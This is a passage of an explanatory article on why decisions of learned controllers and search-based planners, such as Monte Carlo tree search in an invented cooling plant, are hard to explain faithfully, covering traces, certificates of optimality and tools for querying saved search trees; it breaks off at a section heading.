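# Why some decisions of AI control systems cannot be explained: large searches, real-time loops and the limits of post-hoc explanation

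## Control decisions and what it means to explain one

A control system measures a physical process and acts on it, over and over, to keep it where its operators want it. A thermostat is one, and so is the autopilot of an aircraft. Engineers traditionally write by hand the rule that turns measurements into actions. More recently they have begun to train it instead, usually as a neural network: a large arithmetic function whose numerical weights a training procedure adjusts until the results are good. Learned controllers have shaped the plasma in experimental fusion machines, raced drones against human champions and run the cooling of large buildings. (AI safety researchers also use "control" for methods of containing a model they do not trust, which is a different subject.)

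A trained rule has no author who could say what it was meant to do. When a controller that uses such a rule does something odd or harmful, an operator, accident investigator or regulator may ask why, and they often get no answer that is both short and true. There may be a mathematical obstacle, an explanation may take too much time or computation to produce, or the logs may lack the necessary information. The obstacle depends on the kind of controller and on what the person wanted to know.

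### The control loop

Engineers call the system being controlled the plant. At each time step *t*, the controller receives an observation oₜ, a list of sensor readings. Its policy π maps the observation to an action aₜ. The action changes the plant, and new readings start the loop again. The control period is the time between successive actions.

Training requires a score, so the designers write a reward function that returns a number rₜ after each step. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) ran the chillers of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building this way. Each observation had 50 sensor values, each action had 12 components, such as temperature targets and on-off commands, and the reward was the negative of the energy the chillers used in five minutes. The goal of training is to find the policy with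 the largest expected return. The return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Many controllers also learn a value estimate, a prediction of the return still to come. V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in that state. Luo and colleagues had their network predict average power over a fixed look-ahead period instead of a discounted sum, partly because building managers find a fixed period easier to understand.

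Control decisions can be modelled mathematically as a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines this as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, and a transition function p that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. Real sensors seldom show the whole state, and the process is then called "partially observable". *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) uses this version for a tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel that confines hot plasma with magnets, because the plasma's behaviour also depends on quantities, such as its temperature, that the controller can rarely read in real time. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach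 to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) models the problem the same way. An action can be sensible given the sensor readings but wrong given the actual state of the plant, so an explanation of the decision has to start from what the sensors reported.

### Searching and reacting

A search-based controller simulates many possible futures before it chooses an action. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) describes the common pattern. The controller finds the sequence of actions that minimises the cost over a fixed number of steps plus an estimate of the cost of everything after them. It applies the first action, discards the rest and plans again at the next step. Bertsekas points out that the game program AlphaZero and model predictive control, an optimisation method long used in chemical plants, share this design. Part of the reason for an action therefore lies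 in later steps that the controller planned and may never carry out.

A feedback controller computes each action directly from the latest observations, without search, and repeats this at a fixed rate. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes one that ran on a tokamak in Lausanne, where a single small network controlled 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. A much larger network estimated values during training but was not used in the live experiments.

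The two kinds overlap somewhat. AlphaZero's training also produces a network that can pick a move immediately, but Bertsekas notes that the program does not play from that network alone because it is too inaccurate. The chiller controller of Luo and colleagues falls between the two kinds. It samples about 100,000 candidate actions, drops those predicted to break a constraint and scores the rest with its value estimate, so it searches over actions without simulating futures step by step. The team chose this design partly because the controller had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting sensor readings, and they judged it difficult to build a policy network whose output would satisfy them all. The controller cut energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes these trials as two field experiments,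 not as a broad rollout.

An invented cooling plant, much simpler than these, has one controller of each kind. A planner chooses one of 10 settings every five minutes, from 1 (weakest cooling) to 10 (strongest), and looks one hour, or 12 steps, ahead. This gives 10¹² possible sequences of settings. Checking them all at a million per second would take more than eleven days, but each decision is due in five minutes, so the planner can try only a small part of them. Beneath the planner, a small neural network serves as the feedback controller, moving a chilled-water valve 100 times a second to hold the temperature that the current setting specifies. It issues 30,000 valve commands for every choice the planner makes.

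### Four requests behind one word

At 14:00 on a mild afternoon, the planner picks setting 8. The building manager expected 5 and asks for an explanation. She might want any of four things, and the same four would apply if she asked about a movement of the valve.

| Request | An answer about the planner | An answer about the valve controller |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the computation | Every simulated hour and the score it received | Every multiplication and addition between the readings and the valve position |
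| Say which inputs mattered | The occupancy forecast counted for most, the outdoor temperature for little | The water temperature counted for most, the pump pressure for little |
| Say why this rather than that | With setting 5, most simulated futures had the building too warm by 15:00 | The valve opened to 60% and not 50% because the water was a degree warmer than the reading that yields 50% |
| Say what aim the action served | To cool the building before the evening crowd arrives | To hold the water at its target temperature |

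An attribution is a set of scores that answers the request about inputs, and a contrastive explanation answers the request about a named alternative. They give different information, so a manager who learns that the occupancy forecast counted most still does not know what was wrong with setting 5.

Everyday language blurs different kinds of explanation, and even a "what if" explanation can change either an input or the action. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that stops for pedestrians. "If the pedestrians had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped" changes an input. "If the car had not stopped, it would have run them over" changes the action and conveys the purpose of stopping by describing the bad consequence. The researchers had 54 people explain the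 behaviour of vehicles in 14 short driving scenes and 382 others rate the explanations. Raters judged explanations by purpose significantly better than those that changed an input. The more an explanation seemed to them to cite a purpose, the better and more trustworthy they found it. Earlier experiments that favoured "what if" explanations used very simple algorithms, such as one that checks a driver's blood alcohol against the legal limit.

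People like explanations that give an aim, but a learned controller's reward function is a less reliable guide to its aims than it seems. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes a drone called Swift, which was trained with a reward of four parts: progress towards the next gate, keeping the camera pointed at that gate, smooth commands, and a penalty for crashing. Although the reward favoured keeping the camera on the gate, human pilots turn to face the next gate earlier than Swift does. Kaufmann and colleagues propose that Swift may have learned to fly some manoeuvres using other cues, such as its inertial sensors. The reward function reflects what the designers wanted over the whole of training, but it does not establish what a particular turn of the drone was for, if it was for anything.

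The amount of behaviour an explanation has to cover also matters. Saulières sorts methods by whether they explain a whole policy, one sequence of events or one action. Luo and colleagues could explain one pattern in their controller's behaviour quite well. In some situations it made the condenser water colder than the standard rules would, which used extra power in the cooling towers but saved more than that in the chillers. This does not explain why the controller chose a particular combination of 12 values on a particular morning.

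### A complete trace that explains nothing

Tracing the computation is always possible in principle. A controller is a program, and the same weights, readings and random numbers produce the same action through the same arithmetic, so anyone with the weights and a log of the inputs could print every step. For small networks the trace is fairly short. Swift's policy takes 31 numbers, passes them through two layers of 128 units and returns four commands. This requires 31 × 128 + 128 × 128 + 128 × 4 = 20,864 multiplications per action, plus additions and a simple function at each unit. The DIII-D policy of Subbotin and colleagues, with 132 inputs, a middle layer of 256 units and 18 outputs, requires 38,400 multiplications.

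The printout would satisfy the request for a trace, but the manager would understand the decision little better than before. It is equally long for every action, however simple or complicated the reason, and it doesn't show which products affected the result and which cancelled out. It also applies to only one set of readings. If the water temperature changes by a tenth of a degree, every line that depends on it has to be computed again. Kaufmann and colleagues had every weight of Swift's policy, but they still offered only a hypothesis about why it flies tighter turns than the champions, namely that it optimises over a longer stretch of the track.

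A trace can explain a decision when the rule behind it is simple. Suppose the valve obeyed a hand-written rule: opening = k × (measured temperature − target temperature). Its trace is one subtraction and one multiplication, from which a person can tell which input mattered, what other reading would have changed the opening, and what the rule is for. This trace is also an explanation because the rule is a pattern that a person can hold in mind and apply to the next case. Gyevnar and colleagues make a similar distinction between a mechanistic explanation, which gives stable principles of how things work, and a description, which rephrases what happened ("the car stopped because it ground to a halt"). A trace of twenty thousand multiplications is closer to a description.

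Šekrst and Geld (2026) make a related argument about language models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They discuss a technique in which one network describes another's internal state in English and a third rebuilds the state from the description. They argue that a successful rebuild proves the description contained enough information to identify the state, but that the description can still be wrong about what the state does. A full trace is the extreme case because it contains all the information without explaining any of it.

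### Faithful and plausible

If the raw trace is not a usable explanation, someone has to compress it, and the compressed account can be wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately represent the process that produced the decision. Readers easily confuse the two. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, which they suggest may be the worst case, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the actual basis of the prediction.

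On Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot test whether it is faithful, because people who could tell would not have needed the explanation. Better performance by users does not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the right answers and do better at their task, even though every highlight misstated what the system had used. The preference for purposes that Gyevnar and colleagues measured concerns plausibility rather than faithfulness, because the people who gave the explanations had only watched the scenes.

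There are two broad ways to explain a controller's decisions. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method, applied after training to a controller that was not designed to be readable. The alternative is to make the policy readable by design, for instance as a short list of rules or an equation. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, warn that some post-hoc methods learn from human-written explanations and so produce rationalisations, which can raise trust without being based on how the controller decides. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a claim of readability by design also needs to be verified. They would measure how far and how often an explanation deviates from the real process instead of applying a yes-or-no standard, because every explanation simplifies and so will deviate somewhere.

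### Four senses of "cannot be explained"

People who say that a controller's decision cannot be explained may mean that no short, accurate account of it exists. A valve's position, for example, might depend on so many readings in combination that any rule of a page or less gets a good share of cases wrong. This is the strongest sense of the claim, and it is meaningful only with a stated maximum length and minimum accuracy. Every explanation loses something, but that does not establish the claim, because the loss may be trivial for a given controller. If the claim does hold, faster computers and better logs will not help, and the remaining choices are to accept a rougher account or install a different controller.

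A weaker claim is that a good account exists but takes too much work to find. Šekrst and Geld describe the work behind one well-checked explanation. Researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, found an internal feature that seemed to stand for Texas, and replaced it with one for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". A wrong explanation would have failed this test. But the method took a great deal of human work for each question, in addition to training a substitute network to make the features visible. The valve controller issues 8.64 million commands a day. An investigator might do this much work for one command after an accident, but not for all of them.

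An explanation sometimes arrives too late to use. The DIII-D controller completes a cycle every 250 microseconds, and instabilities in the plasma can grow within milliseconds. Swift reacts in about 40 milliseconds and an expert human pilot in about 220, so no person could read a reason for one of its commands and veto it in time. The five-minute planner leaves more time. Luo and colleagues allowed their controller one minute to decide within each five-minute step, and on a similar schedule a human operator would have a few minutes to read a summary and object. An explanation that comes too late for the operator may still be all that an investigator needs a month later.

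That investigator can also face the last sense of "cannot", in which nobody kept the records or whoever has them will not release them. Luo and colleagues retrained their network every day, so explaining a decision from a given day in March requires that day's weights. Their controller sometimes chose at random among its candidate actions to gather new data, so the true answer to "why this setting?" could be that it was picked at random. The building's own management system could also alter an action for safety before passing it to the equipment. An investigator who has the weights, the random draw and both versions of the action can easily explain the setting. If the log holds only the final setting, the explanation cannot be recovered, however simple the decision was, and a manager whose supplier will not share the records is in the same position.

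## Why a decision reached by search may have no short explanation

Suppose the supplier of the cooling plant gave the building manager the complete record of a decision. She could inspect everything the planner computed before it chose a setting and still not find a short answer to her question. The choice depends on thousands of simulated futures, nearly all of which never happened. A single search small enough to check by hand gives an idea of how much of this an answer would have to include.

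### How Monte Carlo tree search picks an action

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows a tree of simulated futures and spends most simulations on the branches that look promising. It is best known from the Go program AlphaGo and its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, but *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that it works for any Markov decision process. Each node is a state of the plant, and each edge is an action a taken in a state s. For every edge, the program stores a visit count N(s,a), a mean value Q(s,a) and a prior P(s,a). The prior is a neural network's estimate, made before any search, of how promising the action is.

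*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a simulation into four phases. The program begins with selection: it starts at the current state and walks down the tree, at each node taking the action with the largest value of

Q(s,a) + c·P(s,a)·√N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)),

where N(s) counts the visits to the node and c is a constant. The first term favours actions that have done well so far. The second is a bonus for actions with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as an action's visits accumulate. When the walk leaves the known tree, the program adds the new state (expansion) and has a network estimate the return from there (evaluation). During backup it passes this estimate, v, back up the path. *AlphaDDA* (2021) gives the arithmetic: for every edge on the path, add 1 to N, add v to a running total W, and set Q to W/N.

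When time runs out, the program plays the most-visited action at the top of the tree. *AlphaViT* (2024) gives this rule for AlphaZero, and *The Second Type of Uncertainty in Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2020) describes it as typical. Choosing the action with the highest average value would be riskier, because an average over three or four simulations may be high by luck.

Suppose on another afternoon the plant allows only settings 8, 5 and 2. The planner has run 100 simulations with c = 1.5, and values range from 0 (bad) to 1 (good).

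| Setting | Prior | Visits | Value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.6 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.1475 | 0.6475 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 35 | 0.52 | 0.1250 | 0.6450 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.2500 | 0.6500 |

The planner runs the next simulation on setting 2 because it has hardly tried that setting, even though setting 2 has the lowest value of the three. If that simulation returns 0.40 again, setting 2's score drops to 0.615 and the following simulation goes to setting 8. If it returns 0.70, setting 2's value rises to 0.45 and its score to 0.665, so it gets the next simulation too. But if the search stops at 100 simulations, the planner applies setting 8, although setting 5 has the higher value.

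### What a true answer would have to mention

The manager asks why the planner chose 8 rather than 5. The network gave 8 twice the prior of 5 before the search began, so 8 received more simulations. The planner estimated a slightly higher value for 5, but the search ended before this small difference could reverse the order. It would therefore be false to say that the planner chose 8 because 8 looked better.

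We can check both parts of this answer with the selection rule if we keep the value estimates in the table fixed. With equal priors, 100 simulations would give about 43 visits to setting 5 and 36 to setting 8, so the planner would apply 5. With the original priors, setting 5 would overtake setting 8 after roughly 2,100 simulations. The choice therefore depended on the prior, the constant c, when the search stopped and the convention of choosing the most-visited action, none of which is a fact about the building.

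Searches on real games produce the same mismatch. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) reports the statistics behind single moves that MCTS chose in a range of board games. In a game of Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe, after 24,465 simulations, the program played a move with an estimated 54.04% chance of winning, although another move with fewer visits had an estimate 0.02 percentage points higher. In a game of Gomoku (five in a row), 95 of the 221 available moves had a higher estimated chance than the one it played. The best of them had an estimate of 100%, presumably because the program had tried it only a few times. That version of MCTS also considered how well a move did whenever it appeared later in a simulation, and this helped to determine its choice. An explanation that mentioned only the estimated chances would have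 supported a different move.

The account of setting 8 is short and accurate, and *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) gives a general form for such accounts. It shows that AlphaZero's selection rule approximately solves an optimisation problem that balances high value against staying close to the prior. Anyone who has the priors, the values and the number of simulations can therefore predict roughly how the visits will be distributed.

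But this leaves the values unexplained. The 0.52 for setting 5 is an average of 35 network estimates, each for a different simulated state, and the planner reached those states through further choices that depended on other priors and values. Explaining the 0.52 would mean explaining those choices too, and eventually how the network produced its estimates. Even if that network were no larger than the drone Swift's policy, which uses 20,864 multiplications a pass, one decision with 100,000 simulations would take about two billion multiplications.

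A summary of the tree has to leave out almost all of this. Kowalski and colleagues observe that people can decode relatively little from the tree itself, and that most of it is hard to put into readable form. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) add in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* that visit counts and values do not directly explain why the program rejected the alternatives. Both groups build tools that turn saved trees into sentences, but such a tool has to select from the record, which contains very little about many of the alternatives.

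### Unvisited branches

With all 10 settings allowed, the planner again has 10¹² possible sequences. A simulation follows one path, so 100,000 simulations can cover at most one sequence in ten million. Most simulations will not reach the twelfth step. If the planner spread them evenly, they would not quite fill the first five levels of the tree, which cover the first 25 minutes of the hour. For each state where a simulation ended, the value network estimates the value of the remaining steps as a single number.

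If the manager asks about a particular schedule, such as gentle cooling for half an hour followed by a burst at full strength, the true answer is usually that the planner never evaluated it, because the network's priors directed the search to other schedules or a few early estimates were low.

Neglect of this kind is weak evidence that a branch is bad. MCTS is guaranteed to converge on the best action only given infinite time, as Lu and colleagues note. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) shows how slow convergence can be. In its example, the program follows a chain of D steps and may leave or continue at each one. With D = 20, the reward is 0.95 for leaving at once, 0.90 for leaving one step later, and so on down to 0, but continuing to the end earns a reward of 1. Every early simulation suggests leaving at the first step.

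Orseau and Munos prove that, with equal priors, AlphaZero's selection rule needs a number of simulations that grows doubly exponentially with the depth D to reach the end for the first time. For D = 20 and a typical constant, their formula gives at least 10⁷⁷ simulations. The figure they print is even larger, but it does not follow from the formula. Searching every path of a two-action tree of that depth would take about a million steps.

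The chain is an artificial worst case, and a prior that favoured continuing would change the result, but a mild version of the same problem can occur in a cooling plant. If cooling the building early uses energy at every step and helps only when the evening crowd arrives, the first simulations of that plan will score poorly. The search tree will record low values and few visits for the plan, and it will be wrong to explain them as a considered rejection.

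### Proving that nothing better exists

The manager may care less about how the planner arrived at 8 than about whether 8 was right. The planner could show her that 8 was right without describing its search, but it would have to supply a certificate, which is evidence she can use to check the claim without repeating the search.

Proving that a plan works is much easier than proving that no better plan exists. To prove that some plan keeps the building below 24 degrees using less than 500 kilowatt-hours, the manager can run one such plan's 12 settings through the simulator and read off the temperatures and the energy. To prove that no plan does so with less energy, she needs evidence that covers every alternative. According to *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025), programs that check plans are routine, because a plan serves as its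 own certificate, while methods for certifying that a plan is optimal are "still in [their] infancy".

Their method relies on an invariant, a statement about states and costs that is true at the start and that no action can make false. Suppose the plant must cool a tank of water from 14 to 8 degrees, and each kilowatt-hour lowers the temperature by at most a tenth of a degree. Then the temperature is always at least 14 minus a tenth of the kilowatt-hours used so far. This is true at the start, when no energy has been used, and no setting can make it false. Reaching 8 degrees with less than 60 kilowatt-hours would violate it, so every plan needs at least 60. If the planner has a plan that uses exactly 60, this short argument proves that none of the 10¹² sequences can use less.

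Dold and colleagues make planning software output such an invariant with formal proofs of the three steps, as a certificate that an independent program can check. They do this for A*, a standard search algorithm that uses optimistic cost estimates to rule out branches, and report an overhead that is modest compared with the search. They also measure the time needed to check a certificate relative to its length, and a certificate may be longer than the one for the tank.

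Complexity theory gives a reason to expect that some explanations will be long. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate, meaning one whose length and checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. Questions of the form "Is there a 12-step plan that costs less than 500?" are in NP because the plan itself is the certificate. coNP is the class of questions for which every "no" has a short certificate. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ, but most researchers in the field believe they do.

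Planning over a given number of steps is NP-complete, so any question in NP translates into a planning question of similar size with the same answer. If every true statement of the form "no better plan exists" had a short certificate, so would every "no" answer to a question in NP, and NP would equal coNP. So if NP differs from coNP, no method can give short certificates for all planning problems, whatever the certificate format or the speed of the hardware.

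This result concerns the worst cases in an unlimited family of problems. It does not show that any particular cooling plant is among them, and the tank is an example of one that is not. The result also concerns only whether a decision was the best available. An MCTS planner does not guarantee the best decision, so the record of what it did is not defective for lacking a proof that the decision was best.

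Planning researchers measure how hard a problem is by its width, roughly the number of facts a search has to track together to find a best plan. *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan* (2026) shows that width is hard to approximate even when the only optimal plan is known. The paper traces this difficulty to the other states the system could have reached after the same number of steps. When all optimal plans pass through the same states, the size of the smallest certificate of width depends on those other states.

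### When the weather is an opponent

So far we have assumed that the simulator is exact. But real buildings face disturbances, such as a heatwave or a crowd that arrives early, and a cautious designer may want a guarantee that holds for the worst of them. The problem then resembles a two-player game in which the planner and an opponent take turns, with the planner choosing a setting and the opponent choosing the most harmful disturbance.

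Even a plan that works is no longer its own certificate, because it needs an answer to every disturbance. Let each side have b options at every turn and let d be the total number of turns. To prove that the planner can secure at least a certain result, it is enough to give one setting at each of its turns, but the proof must follow every response. For even d, this leaves b^(d/2) final states to check. To prove that the planner can secure no more than that result, someone has to follow every setting but needs only one damaging response to each, which gives b^(d/2) again. The two sets share one final state. The general formula, for odd and even d, is

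b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets round d/2 up and down. With b = 10 and d = 12, which is six settings and six disturbances or half an hour of cooling, the smallest proof has 1,999,999 final states out of 10¹². For the full hour it has about two trillion.

*Learning to Play* (2026) calls this structure the critical tree and contrasts it with the critical path, the sequence of best actions. The path for half an hour has 12 steps, while the tree that proves its value has two million leaves. Any algorithm must examine at least that many leaves to be certain of the value. *An Information Theoretic Analysis of Decision in Computer Chess* (2011) gives the same formula for the best case of alpha-beta, the standard method for skipping irrelevant branches in game programs. Alpha-beta reaches this best case when the first option it tries in each position is always the best.

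The bound assumes that the tree is regular and that no two branches lead to the same position. According to *Research Re* (2024), a study of game-tree search, the true minimum may be significantly smaller when different sequences of moves reach the same position. This often happens in a building. For example, cooling hard and then gently may leave the water at the same temperature as cooling gently and then hard. If we ignore the adversary and assume that the rest of the hour depends only on the water temperature, rounded to one of 1,000 levels, a program could work backwards from the end of the hour, finding the best setting for each level at each step. This takes 12 × 1,000 × 10 = 120,000 small calculations instead of a search through 10¹² sequences, and it finds the exact optimum.

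### A vast space with a short proof

The merging of states suggests that the number of alternatives does not reliably predict the length of a proof. Linear programming is a clearer example. A linear program minimises a weighted sum of decision variables, subject to limits on other weighted sums of those variables. The variables can take any value within the constraints, so there are usually infinitely many possible plans.

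Suppose two chillers must deliver at least 100 units of cooling in an hour. Chiller A can supply up to 60 units at a cost of 2 each, and chiller B up to 80 units at a cost of 3 each. The planner proposes 60 units from A and 40 from B, which costs 2 × 60 + 3 × 40 = 240. The manager wants to know whether any other split is cheaper. Write x and y for the amounts from A and B. For every possible plan,

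2x + 3y = 3(x + y) − x ≥ 3 × 100 − 60 = 240,

because x + y must be at least 100 and x can be at most 60. No plan costs less than 240, and a reader can verify this in under a minute.

The certificate consists of two numbers, 3 and 1, called dual prices. The cooling requirement has a price of 3 because one more unit of demand would have to come from B. The capacity of A has a price of 1 because one more unit of it would replace a unit from B and save 1. If a linear program has an optimal plan, linear-programming duality guarantees that a set of dual prices can prove the plan optimal, with at most one price for each constraint. A program with 10,000 constraints therefore needs at most 10,000 prices, however many plans it allows.

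Dual prices also come close to the explanation the manager wanted. They show that A is full, that B supplies every extra unit, and that moving a unit from A to B would cost 1 more. This is both a proof and a contrastive explanation, and it remains valid if demand rises a little.

Now suppose chiller B can only be off or run at its full 80 units. Switching it off leaves at most 60 units, which is too few. The best plan therefore runs B at a cost of 240 and gets another 20 units from A for 40, a total of 280. The manager can still use the old prices to prove that no plan costs less than 240, so she knows that 280 is at most 17% above the optimum, but she can no longer use them to prove that it *is* the optimum. To prove that, she has to consider two cases, B on and B off. With 20 such switches there are about a million combinations. It may be possible to rule out most of them together with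 a good argument, but duality no longer guarantees that a short one exists. The chillers that Luo and colleagues controlled had on-off commands of this kind.

A decision can therefore be easy to justify even when it has a huge number of alternatives. The linear program has infinitely many, and its proof takes one line. Such proofs rely on structure, such as an objective that adds up in a simple way or many routes that lead to the same state, which lets one statement cover a huge number of alternatives. A planner that simulates the building with a learned network usually lacks the linearity that dual prices depend on. A short certificate might still exist, but no general theorem provides it, so someone would have to find it.

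### Best moves without a known reason

A justification can be complete and still give a person nothing to understand, as chess endgames show. An endgame tablebase lists every position with a given small set of pieces and records whether perfect play leads to a win, a loss or a draw, and in how many moves. Programmers build it by working backwards, as in the temperature example. They start with all checkmates, find the positions from which one move forces a checkmate, then those one step further back, and continue until nothing changes, when the remaining positions are draws. A program can then play these positions perfectly by looking up the answer. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) contrasts tablebases with ordinary chess engines, which search forwards and in most positions give no absolute guarantee about their moves.

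Chess endgame tables for up to seven pieces are complete, and their most compact form takes about 18 terabytes. A partial table for eight pieces takes 63 tebibytes, according to *Op1*, the announcement by the chess site Lichess. *Tablebase revelations* (2026) reports that this partial table contains a win that takes 584 moves, and that every advance in tablebases brings new records that are hard to understand. The chess writer Tim Krabbé said that a grandmaster understands the moves in earlier wins of this kind no better than a beginner does.

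These moves come from a complete search that uses no neural network or random sampling. Anyone can inspect an entry in the table and check it against the entries for the positions one move later. The table also shows why a move was chosen over any alternative, since it records that the alternative draws or wins more slowly. But it gives no principle that a player could apply to the next position. A short and accurate explanation of a move is that working backwards from checkmate under the rules of chess produces it. A person could check that explanation only by redoing an enormous calculation, which would not improve their chess.

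A decision found by search may still have a reason that people can use. In 1851 Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling proposed that a lone knight could hold out against two bishops in chess with a defensive fortress. Tablebases later showed that the bishops generally win, in up to 78 moves. The grandmaster John Nunn has since written three books that draw on tablebases to explain endings to players. Some lines that looked arbitrary turned out to contain ideas. Others remain unexplained despite attempts, and nobody can yet say whether there is a reason for them to be found.

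AlphaGo's move 37, from its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, is often mentioned alongside such cases, but unlike a tablebase move, nobody has proved it best. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) notes that the move surprised the commentators and Lee, and that people still discuss it as an example of knowledge only a machine had. It came from an MCTS guided by neural networks. Go is far too large to solve, and AlphaGo's victory does not settle whether another move would have been stronger. The search's priors, values and visit counts would explain why the program played there, but they would not show what the move was good for, which is what Go players wanted to know. People may still be able to learn such knowledge, since Schut and colleagues found that four chess grandmasters could learn unfamiliar ideas from AlphaZero's play.

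## Explaining a saved search tree to a person

Nobody can read a whole saved search tree, so researchers have built tools that let people browse it, check it against a requirement or ask a language model about it. Nearly all of these tools work only if the tree's nodes describe something a person can recognise, such as a temperature or a vehicle's position.

### Browsing the tree

An early example is *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, in which Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) studied an agent that plays Tug of War, a strategy game they made with the StarCraft 2 engine. Each player defends one base in the top lane and one in the bottom lane. Every 30 seconds, both players choose a lane and buy buildings that produce troops, which march and fight on their own. The first player to destroy an enemy base wins.

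The agent looks two rounds ahead. It keeps 20 of its own possible purchases and 10 of the opponent's in the first round, then 5 and 3 in the second, which gives up to 20 × 10 × 5 × 3 = 3,000 final states. Learned components rank the purchases, predict the next state and estimate the chance of winning. The agent then picks the purchase that does best against the opponent's best reply. This method, minimax, is simpler than MCTS and does not use visit counts.

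Lam and colleagues had people check single predictions against the rules of the game, because they did not expect anyone to understand a whole tree. They reasoned that the minimax calculation is sound, so any bad play must come from a wrong prediction. Three of the system's developers and two of its designers spent about four hours using the interface to examine games the agent had lost. They found a prediction that a damaged base would regain health, which the rules don't allow, and predicted troops that no building could have produced. In one simulated future, the agent had lost a base but still had a chance of winning, because the tree continued past the end of the game. A script then found the health error in four of six lost games. The study had no comparison group, and its five users had built the agent, so it is weak evidence that an outside operator could do the same.

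The group later turned this search for errors into database queries. In *Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022), a user writes a rule such as "a base's health never increases", and the program lists every predicted step that breaks it. In one lost game, the opponent's top base gained health in 26,540 of the 103,520 predicted steps. The agent still won 80% to 90% of its games against other agents. Seven graduate students who were new to the game wrote 126 rules in two-hour sessions. The researchers judged that 98 of these rules followed from the game's own rules, 12 were reasonable suspicions and 16 were wrong. A fixed procedure also seems to help. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) found that people who followed a structured "after-action review" found an agent's faults more effectively.

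A quarter of the predicted steps in that game were impossible, so an explanation taken from a search tree may describe events that could never happen. Suppose the manager learns that the planner rejected setting 5 because the building became too warm in most simulated futures. This can be an accurate account of what the planner computed, but whether the building would really have overheated depends on how good the simulator is.

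### Checking the tree against a requirement

Most operators would rather ask a question than browse the search tree. *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for the dispatchers of a paratransit service, in which passengers request trips and share vehicles. When a request arrives, MCTS simulates possible later requests and assigns the passenger to a vehicle. A dispatcher might ask whether the passenger will arrive late, or why a closer vehicle did not get the trip.

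The tool translates the question into computation tree logic, a formal language for statements about branching futures. The operator A means "on every path" and G means "at every state along it". The formula

AG(t_est ≤ t_d + t_a)

therefore means that in every simulated future, at every point, the estimated arrival time t_est is no later than the requested time t_d plus an allowed margin t_a. The building manager's version might be AG(temperature ≤ 24).

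The dispatcher fills in a question template, and the program turns it into a formula and checks it against the nodes of the tree. A single late arrival in 150 simulated scenarios makes the formula false, so a plain yes or no would be of little use. The program therefore also counts the violations, calculates their average and range, and puts the numbers into a prepared sentence. In one example, a passenger wants to arrive at 5:33, and the program reports a late arrival in about 10% of about 150 simulated scenarios, with an average delay of 23 minutes. If the dispatcher asks about another vehicle, the program first checks whether that vehicle would break a hard constraint, such as its capacity, and then whether it would be less efficient.

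An and colleagues surveyed 82 people recruited through a mass email network and institute Slack messages. For each of five scenarios, participants saw the planner's decision with a map, a drawing of the search tree and the tool's text. They rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on whether they understood it, found it satisfying, thought it complete and could use it to judge the planner's reliability. The text scored highest on all four questions in all five scenarios, and people who already knew MCTS preferred it too. But about 73% of participants were unfamiliar with paratransit, so most were not the dispatchers the tool was meant for.

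Ratings like these measure how plausible an explanation seems, not how faithful it is to the search. Better evidence of faithfulness is that the program computes its figures directly from the tree. The wording still overstates what those figures mean. MCTS favours promising branches, so a violation at 10% of the nodes does not mean there is a 10% chance that the passenger will be late. The tool's printed answer about an alternative vehicle is also weak, because it compares the two vehicles' scores, 192 against 35, as if MCTS always chose the option with the higher score. Such a comparison could not have explained why the cooling planner preferred setting 8 to setting 5.

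### Adding a language model to the logic

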